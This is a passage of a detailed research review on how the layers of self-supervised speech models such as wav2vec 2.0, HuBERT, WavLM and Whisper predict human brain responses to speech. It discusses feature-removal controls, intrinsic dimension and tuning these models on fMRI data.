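But much of the gap was already present at the convolutional output, before the network used any context. The difference there was about half the size of the later difference for English and nearly three-quarters for Mandarin. A frame at that point covers too little sound to contain a word or even most phonemes. Some of the early gap may come from sounds that are common in one language and rare in the other, or from differences between the recordings. The English recordings were single sentences by hundreds of speakers,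 while the Mandarin ones were longer passages by ten speakers. The increase with depth is therefore more informative than the total gap.

The main comparison also changed the network's language and the listeners' language at the same time. An English-trained network may represent Mandarin poorly and so predict responses to Mandarin poorly, whether or not the listener understands it. To isolate the effect of the listeners' knowledge, researchers would have to compare the two groups using the same network and the same speech.

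Millet and colleagues compared native and foreign networks, which differed only in their training language, while people always listened to their own language. Training on the listener's language improved the match, mainly in the superior temporal sulcus and the middle temporal gyrus, but the average gain was the 0.002 mentioned above.

Brain recordings alone provide some evidence that the listener's knowledge matters. PsyPost describes an experiment in which the STG responded strongly to both familiar and unfamiliar languages, but its activity dropped sharply at the end of each word only when the language was familiar. If most of the STG's response is the same for any language, that would help explain why a network trained on a foreign language predicts it nearly as well as one trained on the listener's own.

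Deeper layers are also more language-specific. In their later study of electrode recordings, Keshishian and colleagues found that the English and French versions of their recogniser were very similar in their first three layers and then steadily diverged. Pitch could be recovered equally well from both, and the French version also represented English phonemes, the likelihood of phoneme sequences and word frequency fairly well. It was weaker on features that depend on knowing English words, such as how surprising a phoneme is given the word so far.

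An untrained version of the model resembled the English-trained one only weakly, even in the early layers, and represented none of the features well, so nonlinear steps alone don't produce linguistic content. Fadelli reports that the brain-like strategy emerged only with training on a specific language, but that conclusion is based on what the layers contain, not on how well they predict brain responses.

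### Learning in networks and in children

Millet and colleagues chose 600 hours of speech because infants hear roughly that much in early language acquisition. They also tested whether their networks had specialised in a language as people do. 386 English and French speakers heard three sounds and judged whether the third was more like the first or the second. The networks were given the same task, using distances between the sounds in the fifth transformer layer. People did better with sounds from their own language, and networks did better with sounds from the language they had been trained on. The untrained and non-speech networks did worst.

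A network can therefore acquire a preference for the sounds of one language from a plausible amount of speech without labels. These results don't show whether it learns as a child does, because training took 400,000 updates, which reuse the same recordings many times, and the fMRI listeners were adults who had already learned their language. Keshishian and colleagues suggest that the training process could serve as a model of how infants or second-language learners acquire speech. Testing this would require comparing brain recordings from learners at several stages with copies of the network saved during training. If the parallel holds, the match with shallow, language-general layers should appear first, and the match with deeper layers should develop as children learn the words of their language.

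## Whether late layers match language areas through sound, phonemes or words

A late layer of HuBERT could predict activity in the angular gyrus without containing any information about meaning. In a spoken story, loudness, speaking rate, phonemes and words all change along with the meaning, so any of them could produce the match.

A layer could match a language area through words by representing either which word was said or what it means. If it represented only which word was said, its representation of "boat" would be much the same whoever said it, but no closer to "ship" than to "bone". Such a layer could still predict an area that handles meaning, because the regression can fit the area's response to each word separately. If the layer represented meaning instead, "boat" would be close to "ship", and the regression could use the area's response to one to predict its response to the other.

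### What HuBERT's layer 9 shares with known features

Vaidya and colleagues used variance partitioning to compare HuBERT's layers 1 and 9 with spectrotemporal features, articulatory features, and word vectors that combine lexical and semantic information. Each of the six comparisons paired one layer with one feature set.

| Known features | Compared with layer 1 | Compared with layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
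| Spectrotemporal | Mostly shared, with little unique to either | Partly shared, with a lot unique to the layer |
| Articulatory | Layer better in early auditory cortex, features better further to the side and back of the temporal lobe | Partly shared, with little or nothing unique to the features |
| Word vectors | Layer better in auditory cortex, vectors better in high-level areas | Mostly shared, with a weaker version of the same regional pattern |

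Layer 9 therefore contains nearly all the information that spectrotemporal and articulatory features provide for predicting brain activity, and much of what the word vectors provide. This explains how one layer can predict so many areas well. It also means the layer could predict activity in a language area well using only information about sound.

The overlap with the word vectors is hard to interpret because Vaidya and colleagues did not remove the sound features from that comparison. Word vectors change with each new word, so they also reflect speaking rate. In the earlier fMRI study by de Heer and colleagues, similar vectors could explain most of what articulatory features explained. Some of the variance that layer 9 shares with the word vectors may therefore come from phonemes or timing.

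The word vectors also explained some unique variance in high-level areas, so layer 9 lacks part of the lexical or semantic information that predicts activity there. The comparison can't show whether the missing information is lexical or semantic. Vaidya and colleagues tested word identity separately, but only with probes on the layers, not in the brain.

### Removing sound features from the layers

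In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) removed known features from the models and measured how much of the match with the brain remained. They used public fMRI recordings of six people who both listened to and read the same 11 stories. In the reading sessions, each word stayed on the screen for as long as the speaker had taken to say it. They fitted their models on ten stories (3,737 images) and tested them on the eleventh (291 images).

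The researchers tested two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper, and three text models, BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5. They removed one set of features at a time from each layer, using the same kind of subtraction that Huo and Dunbar used for phonemes. They then trained encoding models on what remained and compared the scores with those of the original layer.

The removed features included the number of letters and words in each two-second image, single phonemes and pairs of phonemes, several measures of the sound spectrum, 22 articulatory features and 108 "phonological" features. The main results are averages over models, layers and types of feature.

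In late language regions, the speech models' scores fell to chance for both listening and reading, while the text models kept most of theirs. Removing the phonological features alone lowered scores there by more than 80% for the speech models and about 10% for the text models. Since the scores are based on correlations, an 80% drop means a layer explains only about 4% of the variance it explained before.

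The speech models did better in early auditory cortex, where they still predicted responses well above chance after the removal. Removing the phonological features again caused the largest drop, more than 50%.

The models normally received two seconds of sound at a time, which is too short for most sentences. Oota and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 16, 32 and 64 seconds, and the results held. They conclude that speech models lack the semantic information that late language regions process, and that the similarities Vaidya and Millet reported come largely from low-level features.

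### What the removed features contain

That conclusion depends on whether the phonological features describe only sound. According to PyPI's *Phonological features*, the documentation for the software that computes them, they come from Phonet, a toolkit that estimates how likely each of 18 classes of speech sound is at every moment. The software then calculates six statistics for each class, including the mean and maximum. Phonet makes its estimates with recurrent networks trained on speech, so Oota and colleagues removed one speech network's output from another's.

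The articulatory features describe much the same speech sounds, but removing them from the speech models lowered the scores in early auditory cortex by less than 20%. The phonological features must therefore contain other information. They correlate at 0.62 to 0.70 with the number of letters, phonemes and words in each two-second image, so part of the difference may come from how much the speaker said in that time.

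How much the scores drop when a feature set is removed depends partly on how finely the set describes the sound, not just on the kind of information it contains. Removing an 80-band mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands roughly follow human hearing, lowered the scores in early auditory cortex by more than 40%. Removing the energy in 26 frequency bands lowered them by less than 20%, though both feature sets describe the spectrum.

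Sound features can also carry information about words. When Oota and colleagues removed pairs of phonemes from BERT, its scores in late language regions fell by 20 to 40% for reading. BERT receives only text, so the removal must have taken out information about words. The researchers suggest this is because many short words consist of just two phonemes. Removing phoneme pairs from a speech model could remove word identity in the same way. Removing the phonological features is less likely to do this, because 108 summary statistics for two seconds of speech contain little information about which words occurred.

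The reading sessions support the researchers' broader warning about low-level features. In people who were reading silently, speech models given the recorded stories predicted early visual cortex better than late language regions. There is no reason to expect early visual cortex to represent a voice, so the match must come from something the recording and the printed words share, such as how many words appeared in two seconds.

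Incomplete removal could also affect the results. When Huo and Dunbar subtracted phonemes from HuBERT's first layer without first putting all its numbers on the same scale, a probe identified phonemes 97% of the time, compared with 70% before the subtraction. The subtraction had left behind, or even added, traces of the labels. A similar problem in Oota and colleagues' study could have inflated the scores that remained in early auditory cortex, but it can't explain why the scores in late language regions disappeared.

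### Context shared by wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2

*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* (2023) seems to show the opposite. It compared wav2vec 2.0 with GPT-2 using electrode recordings from 16 English speakers as they listened to 599 sentences. Of 4,388 electrodes, 822 responded to speech, mostly over the superior temporal gyrus (STG), the sensorimotor cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, which lies just in front of the angular gyrus.

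wav2vec 2.0 received the audio and GPT-2 the transcript. The speech model predicted the recordings better, but in auditory cortex the two models' predictions had nearly 50% of their variance in common. The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis to find the 50 pairs of weighted sums that the two models shared most closely. These shared components accounted for most of the brain response that the models predicted. What remained of GPT-2 added little, while what remained of wav2vec 2.0 added more.

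To find out what the shared components contained, the researchers related them to sound, word meaning and context. They represented sound with a mel spectrogram, the meaning of single words with GloVe vectors, and context with a middle layer of GPT-2, after removing whatever its first layer could predict. The contextual part of the shared components predicted brain activity about as well as all the shared components together, and significantly better than the sound or word-meaning parts. The researchers conclude that speech models can learn linguistically relevant information from sound alone.

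However, the comparison is biased towards context. The researchers broke down shared components that were weighted sums of numbers from GPT-2. Their measure of context also came from GPT-2, so that measure would match the components more closely than a spectrogram or GloVe could, whatever the components represent. The researchers also scored each part without removing what it shared with the others, so some of the contextual part's success may come from sound or timing.

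Context could also include more than meaning, such as grammar, how predictable a word is, or how far into the sentence it comes. GloVe gives every occurrence of "boat" the same vector, so the vector identifies the word as well as describing its meaning. The study is good evidence that a speech model and a text model predict auditory cortex through overlapping information, but weak evidence that the overlap is semantic.

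### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare the same brain areas. The electrode study's main result concerns auditory cortex, which it defines to include the STG and the middle temporal gyrus. Oota and colleagues also found that speech models predict more in early auditory cortex than the models' low-level features explain. They found a complete loss of prediction only in late language regions, which include the angular gyrus and parts of the frontal lobe. The electrode study had few responsive sites in those regions.

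The areas overlap, though, because Oota and colleagues counted the superior temporal sulcus and the front of the STG as late language regions. Their average therefore combines areas that respond to speech sounds with areas linked to meaning, which could hide a difference between the two.

The two procedures also treat shared information in opposite ways. Removing sound features from a layer also removes the variance they share from the layer's score, which makes that variance look like a contribution from sound. Extracting what two models have in common treats the shared part as evidence for whatever both models are supposed to represent. Information correlated with both sound and words therefore counts as sound in one study and as context in the other.

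The recording method may matter too, because fMRI mostly reflects slower properties of speech, such as how much someone says, which gives the low-level features an advantage. But fMRI alone doesn't produce the loss that Oota and colleagues found. Vaidya and colleagues used fMRI with similar stories, and layer 9 of HuBERT still explained a lot of variance that the articulatory features did not. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared audio and semantic features using fMRI from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. Most regions drew on information shared by the two sets of features, and the unique contributions of each set shifted gradually from early sensory to higher-order areas.

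Brain area and procedure therefore explain most of the disagreement. The effect of the recording method is unknown, because no one has applied both procedures to the same recordings.

### How the shared information changes with depth

Shimizu and colleagues examined every layer of three large models: HuBERT (48 layers), Whisper's encoder (32) and WavLM (24). They used recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They compared each layer with six sets of features describing the spectrogram, spectrotemporal patterns, whether anyone was speaking, phonemes, grammar and meaning.

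Together, the six sets accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the earliest layers explained and more than 75% of what the latest layers explained. So most of what speech models predict in the brain comes from properties that researchers have already identified. The same may be true of text models. Shimizu and colleagues cite a study in which simple confounds, such as word rate, accounted for most of what GPT2-XL predicted.

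They also made the reverse comparison, measuring what share of the variance explained by a feature set is also explained by a layer. A share of 1 means that the layer contains everything in the feature set that helps predict brain responses.

| Model | Mel spectrogram, highest share | Mel spectrogram, lowest share in later layers | Phonemes, highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 0.90 (layer 0) | 0.61 | 0.95 |
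| WavLM | 0.80 (layer 0) | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Whisper | 0.79 (layer 5) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The share for phonemes rose sharply after the first few layers and stayed high to the end. The shares for grammar and meaning rose more slowly and peaked later. These results are better evidence for an ordered model than probes are, because they cover only information that helps predict brain activity. They support a broad shift from sound to language, but late layers also keep most of the phonetic information and well over half of the spectrogram information. A late layer can therefore match a brain area through sound, phonemes, grammar or meaning.

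Late layers may even match the STG better because of how they represent sound. Shimizu and colleagues measured how much variance Whisper's layers shared with spectrograms covering between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds. Deeper layers lost fine detail from the most recent moments but gained coarser information about the preceding half-second. With the half-second spectrogram, the shared variance fell with depth in Heschl's gyrus but rose in the STG until about layer 16. They attribute this difference to the STG's longer integration windows. Even without any information about phonemes or words, a deep layer of Whisper could therefore predict the STG better than an early layer does.

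WavLM's layers behaved much like Whisper's, but HuBERT's first layer already covered up to half a second of audio, and its later layers mostly lost acoustic information. The researchers trace the difference to how each model records a frame's position in the clip. This makes a longer acoustic window a less likely explanation for the match between HuBERT's deep layers and the STG.

The variance that none of the six feature sets could explain also increased with depth, though in HuBERT it levelled off after the late-middle layers. It was larger in bigger models, and greatest in the STG and the inferior frontal gyrus. Shimizu and colleagues think it reflects high-level information, but it could come from any property of speech that their features describe poorly. Adding the six feature sets to a layer improved its predictions at every depth, so no single layer contained all the useful information.

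### Word identity and word meaning in the brain

To test for meaning, Shimizu and colleagues asked GPT-4 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involved a physical action or a specific location. GPT-4 answered once from the word alone and twice with a few seconds of preceding speech, which gave 168 numbers per word. The researchers isolated the variance that these numbers explained beyond the features for sound, phonemes and grammar, then measured how much of it a speech model could also explain.

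The semantic features explained the most unique variance in part of the inferior frontal gyrus. Across that gyrus, the speech models captured only about 40% of this meaning-related variance. Shimizu and colleagues say further training on brain recordings might help the models capture more.

The models captured more variance when they received longer stretches of speech, up to 5 seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and up to 30 seconds for Whisper. Larger models also captured more. The researchers take the effect of speech length as evidence against a purely acoustic explanation, since low-level features usually depend on shorter stretches of sound.

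Oota and colleagues used small models, which may help explain why they found no sign of meaning. Cheng and colleagues report a similar difference. In speech models, semantic features were generally easiest to decode from late layers, near the ones that best predicted fMRI and ECoG recordings. The smaller WavLM was an exception, and its predictions depended mainly on low-level similarity to auditory cortex. But size is only one possible reason for Oota and colleagues' result, because Shimizu and colleagues also used ECoG instead of fMRI, followed a different procedure, and studied only one of the late language regions that Oota and colleagues averaged over.

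None of this shows that the models represent meaning rather than word identity. Shimizu and colleagues controlled for phonemes and grammar but not for which word someone said. If a layer identifies "boat", a regression can learn how the brain responds to "boat", including the part of the response that depends on its meaning. Longer context doesn't distinguish the two either, because hearing more of a sentence also makes a word easier to recognise. Huo and Dunbar argue that decoding a word's properties with a probe doesn't prove that a model represents meaning, because anyone who knows which word was said can look up those properties.

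How well a speech model's layer identifies words is a poor guide to how much of their meaning it represents. *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (2025) introduces AuriStream, a model that learns by predicting upcoming sound, and tests it separately for phonemes, word identity and word meaning. AuriStream identified words less well than HuBERT and WavLM did, but it achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark of similarity in meaning.

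As a control, Cheng and colleagues made a rough test of how well word identity alone predicts fMRI responses. They assigned each word a random list of numbers and expanded the lists into hundreds of features. These features could mark when words occurred and, at most, which words they were, but contained nothing about sound or meaning. Their average prediction score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of the speech and text models exceeded 0.1. Word labels and timing therefore don't seem to be enough to explain the models' scores, though a speech model's advantage could come from sound as well as meaning.

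Researchers could separate word identity from meaning by holding out words instead of stretches of time. They would fit the encoding model without any instance of "boat" and then test whether it predicts the response to that word. The encoding model could generalize from the responses to "ship" and "canoe" if the layer represents meaning, but not if it only represents word identity. The researchers would also have to rule out predictions based on similar-sounding words such as "bone", since the distances between words in these speech models depend mostly on sound.

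## Why the final layers predict less well, and what training on brain data changes

In the standard 12-layer versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the last layer is not the best predictor of the brain areas that handle meaning, as it should be if depth mirrored the cortex. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* reports how well each layer predicted fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories. In late language regions, the scores peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell until the last layers did about as badly as the early ones.

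In primary auditory regions, the scores peaked around the middle of the network, at the same layer as in late language regions. The two ends of the supposed hierarchy therefore have the same absolute preference. They differ only in relative preference, as in the earlier fMRI map of HuBERT, because the early layers scored close to the peak in primary auditory regions but not in late language regions.

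### Larger models and Whisper

The best layer can also come before the last one in larger models. Cheng and colleagues list the layers with the highest average scores across the brain for two sizes of WavLM and the encoder of a large Whisper. The table also includes each model's layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, the measure of richness that they relate to these scores.

| Model | Layers | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG | Highest intrinsic dimension |
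|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base+ | 12 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Whisper large, encoder | 32 | 32 | 31 | 30 |

Shimizu and colleagues describe the literature differently, citing several studies in which scores rise almost continuously with depth. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) likewise describes a study in which the upper-middle and uppermost layers usually did best. These accounts are compatible if scores climb for most of the network and then dip slightly. The size of the dip varies, and in the electrode recordings by Li and colleagues, HuBERT's scores for sustained responses in the superior temporal gyrus showed no clear fall in the final layers.

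Whisper's encoder is the main exception. In the study that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes, its scores rose steadily with depth, probably because the researchers used only the encoder, whose last layer is in the middle of the whole network. The decoder then turns that layer's output into text. For a small Whisper, the last encoder layer predicted brain activity best in the EEG study by Anderson and colleagues but not in the ECoG study by Ciferri and colleagues.

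Whisper learned from transcripts, so training for speech recognition might prevent the decline too. But Whisper also differs from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in its input, architecture and amount of training data. To isolate the effect of recognition training, researchers would have to compare how well each layer of one self-supervised model predicts brain responses before and after the model is trained to transcribe speech.

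### What the final layers are trained to do

The final layers may predict brain responses less well because they prepare the output that the training task requires, which need not be what the brain represents. This explanation fits wav2vec 2.0 well, since its last layers become more similar to the convolutional output again and lose much of the phoneme information.

A loss of phoneme information can't explain the decline in HuBERT, because its last layer identifies the phoneme in each frame as well as any other layer does. But the eight-listener fMRI study also used a different test, in which a probe had to list all the phonemes in a clip. The probe did worse with the late layers of both models than with the upper-middle ones. HuBERT's last layers may hold information about the current speech sound but less about the sounds around it. That would suit a task that requires one label per 20-millisecond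 frame, and it would make those layers worse at predicting activity in brain areas that combine speech over longer periods.

Part of the decline may also arise because brain studies normally give the model complete recordings, without the masking used in training. In tests by Pasad and colleagues, masking the input made the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 behave more regularly, so researchers could check whether it also helps those layers predict brain responses.

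### The richest layers

Cheng and colleagues combine this explanation with a second one. They argue that a network first builds an increasingly rich and abstract description of its input, then narrows it down to what is needed for the output. The layers just before the narrowing begins should therefore predict brain activity best.

They measure this richness by intrinsic dimension. A point on a rolled-up sheet of paper has three coordinates in space, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, a layer that produces 768 numbers may vary in far fewer than 768 ways.

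To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues gave each model 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds and kept each layer's output at the end of the clip. Every clip thus became a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For each point $i$, they compared the distance to its $2k$-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its $k$-th:

$$\mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2k}}{r_{i,k}} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

If the points are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore requires a distance $2^{1/d}$ times as large, so a typical ratio of 1.41 indicates 2 dimensions and a ratio of 1.07 indicates about 10. Cheng and colleagues found the value of $d$ that best fits the ratios for all the points.

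In all three speech models, intrinsic dimension peaked within two layers of the best layer for predicting the brain. But the exact position of the peak depends on $k$. Doubling $k$ moved it from layer 9 to layer 6 in the smaller WavLM, and halving $k$ moved it from layer 30 to layer 26 in Whisper.

The account doesn't cover auditory cortex. When Cheng and colleagues mapped the relationship voxel by voxel for a text model, it held in most well-predicted areas but not near primary auditory cortex. In speech models, some of the best-predicted voxels are in auditory cortex and depend on acoustic detail. Early layers supply that detail even though they aren't especially rich.

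The smaller WavLM is the more serious exception. Among well-predicted voxels, the average correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and its prediction score was −0.32, −0.06 and −0.08 in the three listeners, compared with 0.41 to 0.49 for the larger WavLM and 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper. Intrinsic dimension may therefore not explain the decline in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models of similar size.

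Cheng and colleagues also tested whether layers predict brain activity because they help predict the next word. In both versions of WavLM, layers that made the next word easier to predict tended to have lower fMRI scores, whereas in Whisper they had higher ones. This counts against next-word prediction as a general explanation. It is weaker evidence about whether WavLM's final layers serve its training objective, because WavLM learned to label hidden frames, not to predict words.

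### How brain-tuning works

Whatever causes the decline, researchers can try to reverse it by training the model on brain recordings. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) developed this procedure for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. They trained a separate copy of each published model for each fMRI participant.

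They paired 16-second stretches of the stories with the participant's brain responses, allowing for the delay in blood flow. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. The model processed the audio as usual, and an added pooling step averaged the frames of its final output into a single list of numbers. A projection head, a set of linear weights for each voxel, turned that list into a predicted brain response.

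Training then reduced the squared difference between the predicted and recorded responses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v \left(y_v - w_v^\top \bar{o}\right)^2, \qquad \bar{o} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the final output for frame $i$, $y_v$ is the response of voxel $v$, and $w_v$ holds the weights for that voxel. Moussa and colleagues adjusted the projection head and the transformer layers but froze the convolutional layers.

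To evaluate the tuned networks, the researchers fitted new encoding models and tested them on a story not used for tuning. Averaged over layers, scores in late language regions rose by about 30% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Whisper's encoder didn't improve significantly there, and none of the models improved significantly in primary auditory regions.

Several controls suggest that the improvement came from the matching brain data. When Moussa and colleagues tuned the models on fMRI responses to the wrong parts of the stories, the scores fell below those of the original models. The scores also fell when they replaced the fMRI responses with the internal activity of a larger Whisper model. Further self-supervised training on the story audio left wav2vec 2.0's performance on speech tasks about the same.

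In all three models, including Whisper, brain-tuning also made the match with late language regions less dependent on power spectra, articulatory features and phoneme sequences. Part of the match that remains after removing these features could still come from word identity or from sound properties that the features describe poorly.

### The order of layers after brain-tuning

The eight-listener study applied the procedure to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and then compared their layers. After the procedure, scores in late language regions mostly rose with depth and were highest in the last layers. In primary auditory regions, the upper-middle and late layers predicted less well than before, while the early layers did about as well.

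The paper describes this as a hierarchy in which early layers best predict primary auditory areas. Its results support a weaker claim, because the middle layers still had the highest scores in those areas, and the early layers scored almost as high. The gap between primary auditory and late language regions did widen, mostly at the late end.

They also trained probes on speech recordings unrelated to the fMRI stories:

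| Probe | Original models | After brain-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral features | Best in early and middle layers | Same, with a slight loss in late layers |
| Word identity (35 spoken commands) | Already very accurate | Little change in accuracy or order |
| Phonemes present in a clip | Best in upper-middle layers | More accurate, best in late layers |
| Phonetic sentence type | Best in upper-middle layers | More accurate, best in late layers |

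The phonetic sentence type is a label from the TIMIT speech collection. It records whether a sentence was chosen to bring out dialect differences, to cover many phonemes in few words, or to provide more natural variety.

Word identity stayed where it was while phonemes moved to the end, which doesn't match the textbook order of phonemes before words. The researchers suggest this may be a good arrangement, because knowing the word helps to identify its sounds. Choosing among 35 commands is also an easy test, which leaves little room for improvement and may not require a lexical level.

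The probes also don't show that the late layers became semantic, because none of the four tests the meaning of words or sentences. Moussa and colleagues take the two phonetic tasks to benefit from semantics because tuning wav2vec 2.0 on the internal activity of a text model, Llama 2, improved performance on them slightly more than brain-tuning did. But a text model's activity also indicates which words someone said, and therefore which phonemes they contain, so the improvement could have come from that information instead.

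Their other evidence on meaning is more direct. For 2,000 words, they compared each word's distance from similar-sounding words with its distance from words of related meaning. In the original models, the gap between the two distances grew or stayed the same in late layers. After brain-tuning it shrank, so the late layers had become less dominated by sound.

### Tuning on selected parts of the brain

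Brain-tuning on the whole cortex favours the areas with the most voxels. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using the smaller WavLM and brain data from three people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. They attached the projection head to layer 9 instead of the last layer, because layer 9 had best predicted brain activity in earlier work on models of this size.

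They also changed far fewer weights by using low-rank adaptation, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds a small learned correction, the product of two thin matrices. The corrections contained 166,000 adjustable numbers and the projection head another 8.5 to 9.9 million, while 68 million stayed frozen. The average prediction score rose by 12.5%, about as much as when the researchers adjusted the whole network.

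After tuning on the whole cortex, predictions for early auditory cortex got worse, although the average score across the larger auditory region rose by 4%. Auditory cortex contributed only 1,300 to 2,700 of the more than 80,000 voxels per person, so it had little influence on the loss. When Vattikonda and colleagues tuned only on auditory cortex, the average gain there was 5.5%. Scores in the rest of the cortex still rose by 11%, compared with 13% after tuning on the whole cortex.

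Probing showed that tuning on the whole cortex reduced the acoustic content of the later layers and increased their similarity to GloVe word vectors, most of all in the deeper layers. Tuning on auditory cortex instead increased the acoustic content of the middle layers. Similarity to GloVe vectors can't distinguish a word's meaning from its identity.

Tuning on a text model's activity nearly matched these results. When Vattikonda and colleagues trained WavLM to predict LLaMA's internal activity, the average brain score rose by 11.1%, and by layer 9 the GloVe probes did as well as they did after tuning on fMRI. Most of the improvement may therefore come from information about words that a transcript could also supply, with brain data adding a little more.

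Cheng and colleagues used the same method to test their account of the best layers. Tuning layer 9 on fMRI raised its intrinsic dimension, prediction score and semantic content. Tuning it on a newer Llama model raised the score and semantic content but not the intrinsic dimension. They had also found that random features with a high intrinsic dimension predicted the brain poorly. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning useful features, not the cause of accurate brain prediction.

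### Generalising to other people and recordings

Vattikonda and colleagues found that a network tuned on one participant's brain data also improved predictions for the others, by at least 7% on average over the cortex and by 1% to 6% within auditory cortex. This suggests that the network learned more than the peculiarities of one person's brain or scanner data.

Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, tuned one network on fMRI responses from three people. They mapped each brain onto a common surface, used one projection head for everyone, and updated the network after each person's response to a given stretch of speech. The tuned network needed about a fifth as much fMRI data as the original models to predict a new person's responses equally well. With all the data, its prediction scores were up to 50% higher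 than theirs.

The improvement also carried over to 16 people from a different dataset, who had listened to a 56-minute story, though predictions for auditory cortex again got slightly worse. Moussa and Toneva averaged the scores over the upper-middle layers, so these results show that the learned features help predict other people's brain activity, but not whether the new order of layers carries over too.

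Electrode recordings gave a different result for auditory cortex. In *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) tuned WavLM's layer 9 on fMRI and used it to predict electrode recordings from nine other people. The predictions improved most in auditory cortex, including for changes in brain activity too fast for fMRI to follow. The gains were small, with the power of the prediction error falling by 1.16% for changes slower than one cycle every four seconds and by 0.6% for faster ones.

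This suggests that brain-tuning doesn't necessarily cause the loss in auditory cortex. The studies differ in other ways, such as the length of the audio clips and which parts of auditory cortex the electrodes covered, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

### Where the new order comes from

The tuning procedure could account for much of the new order. The projection head takes its input from the last layer, and most of the voxels it predicts are in late language regions. Training therefore pushes the last layer more directly than any other to predict those regions, so we would expect it to improve there.

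Testing on new stories and new people guards against memorisation, but not against this effect. BrainWavLM suggests that the position of the head matters, because with the head on layer 9, semantic content increased most in the layers just below it. If the head were on layer 6, the best layer for language regions might well be layer 6. The choice of voxels matters too. If a network were tuned only on auditory cortex, its late layers might predict auditory cortex best, which would reverse the supposed hierarchy.

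Brain-tuning shows that a 12-layer speech model can learn an order closer to the expected one from a few hours of brain data, without labels for phonemes or words, so the architecture doesn't prevent it. But the original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT had already learned from 960 hours of speech, and their last layers still predicted late language regions poorly. The order that appears after tuning is therefore not evidence that learning from speech alone leads a network to the order found in the cortex.
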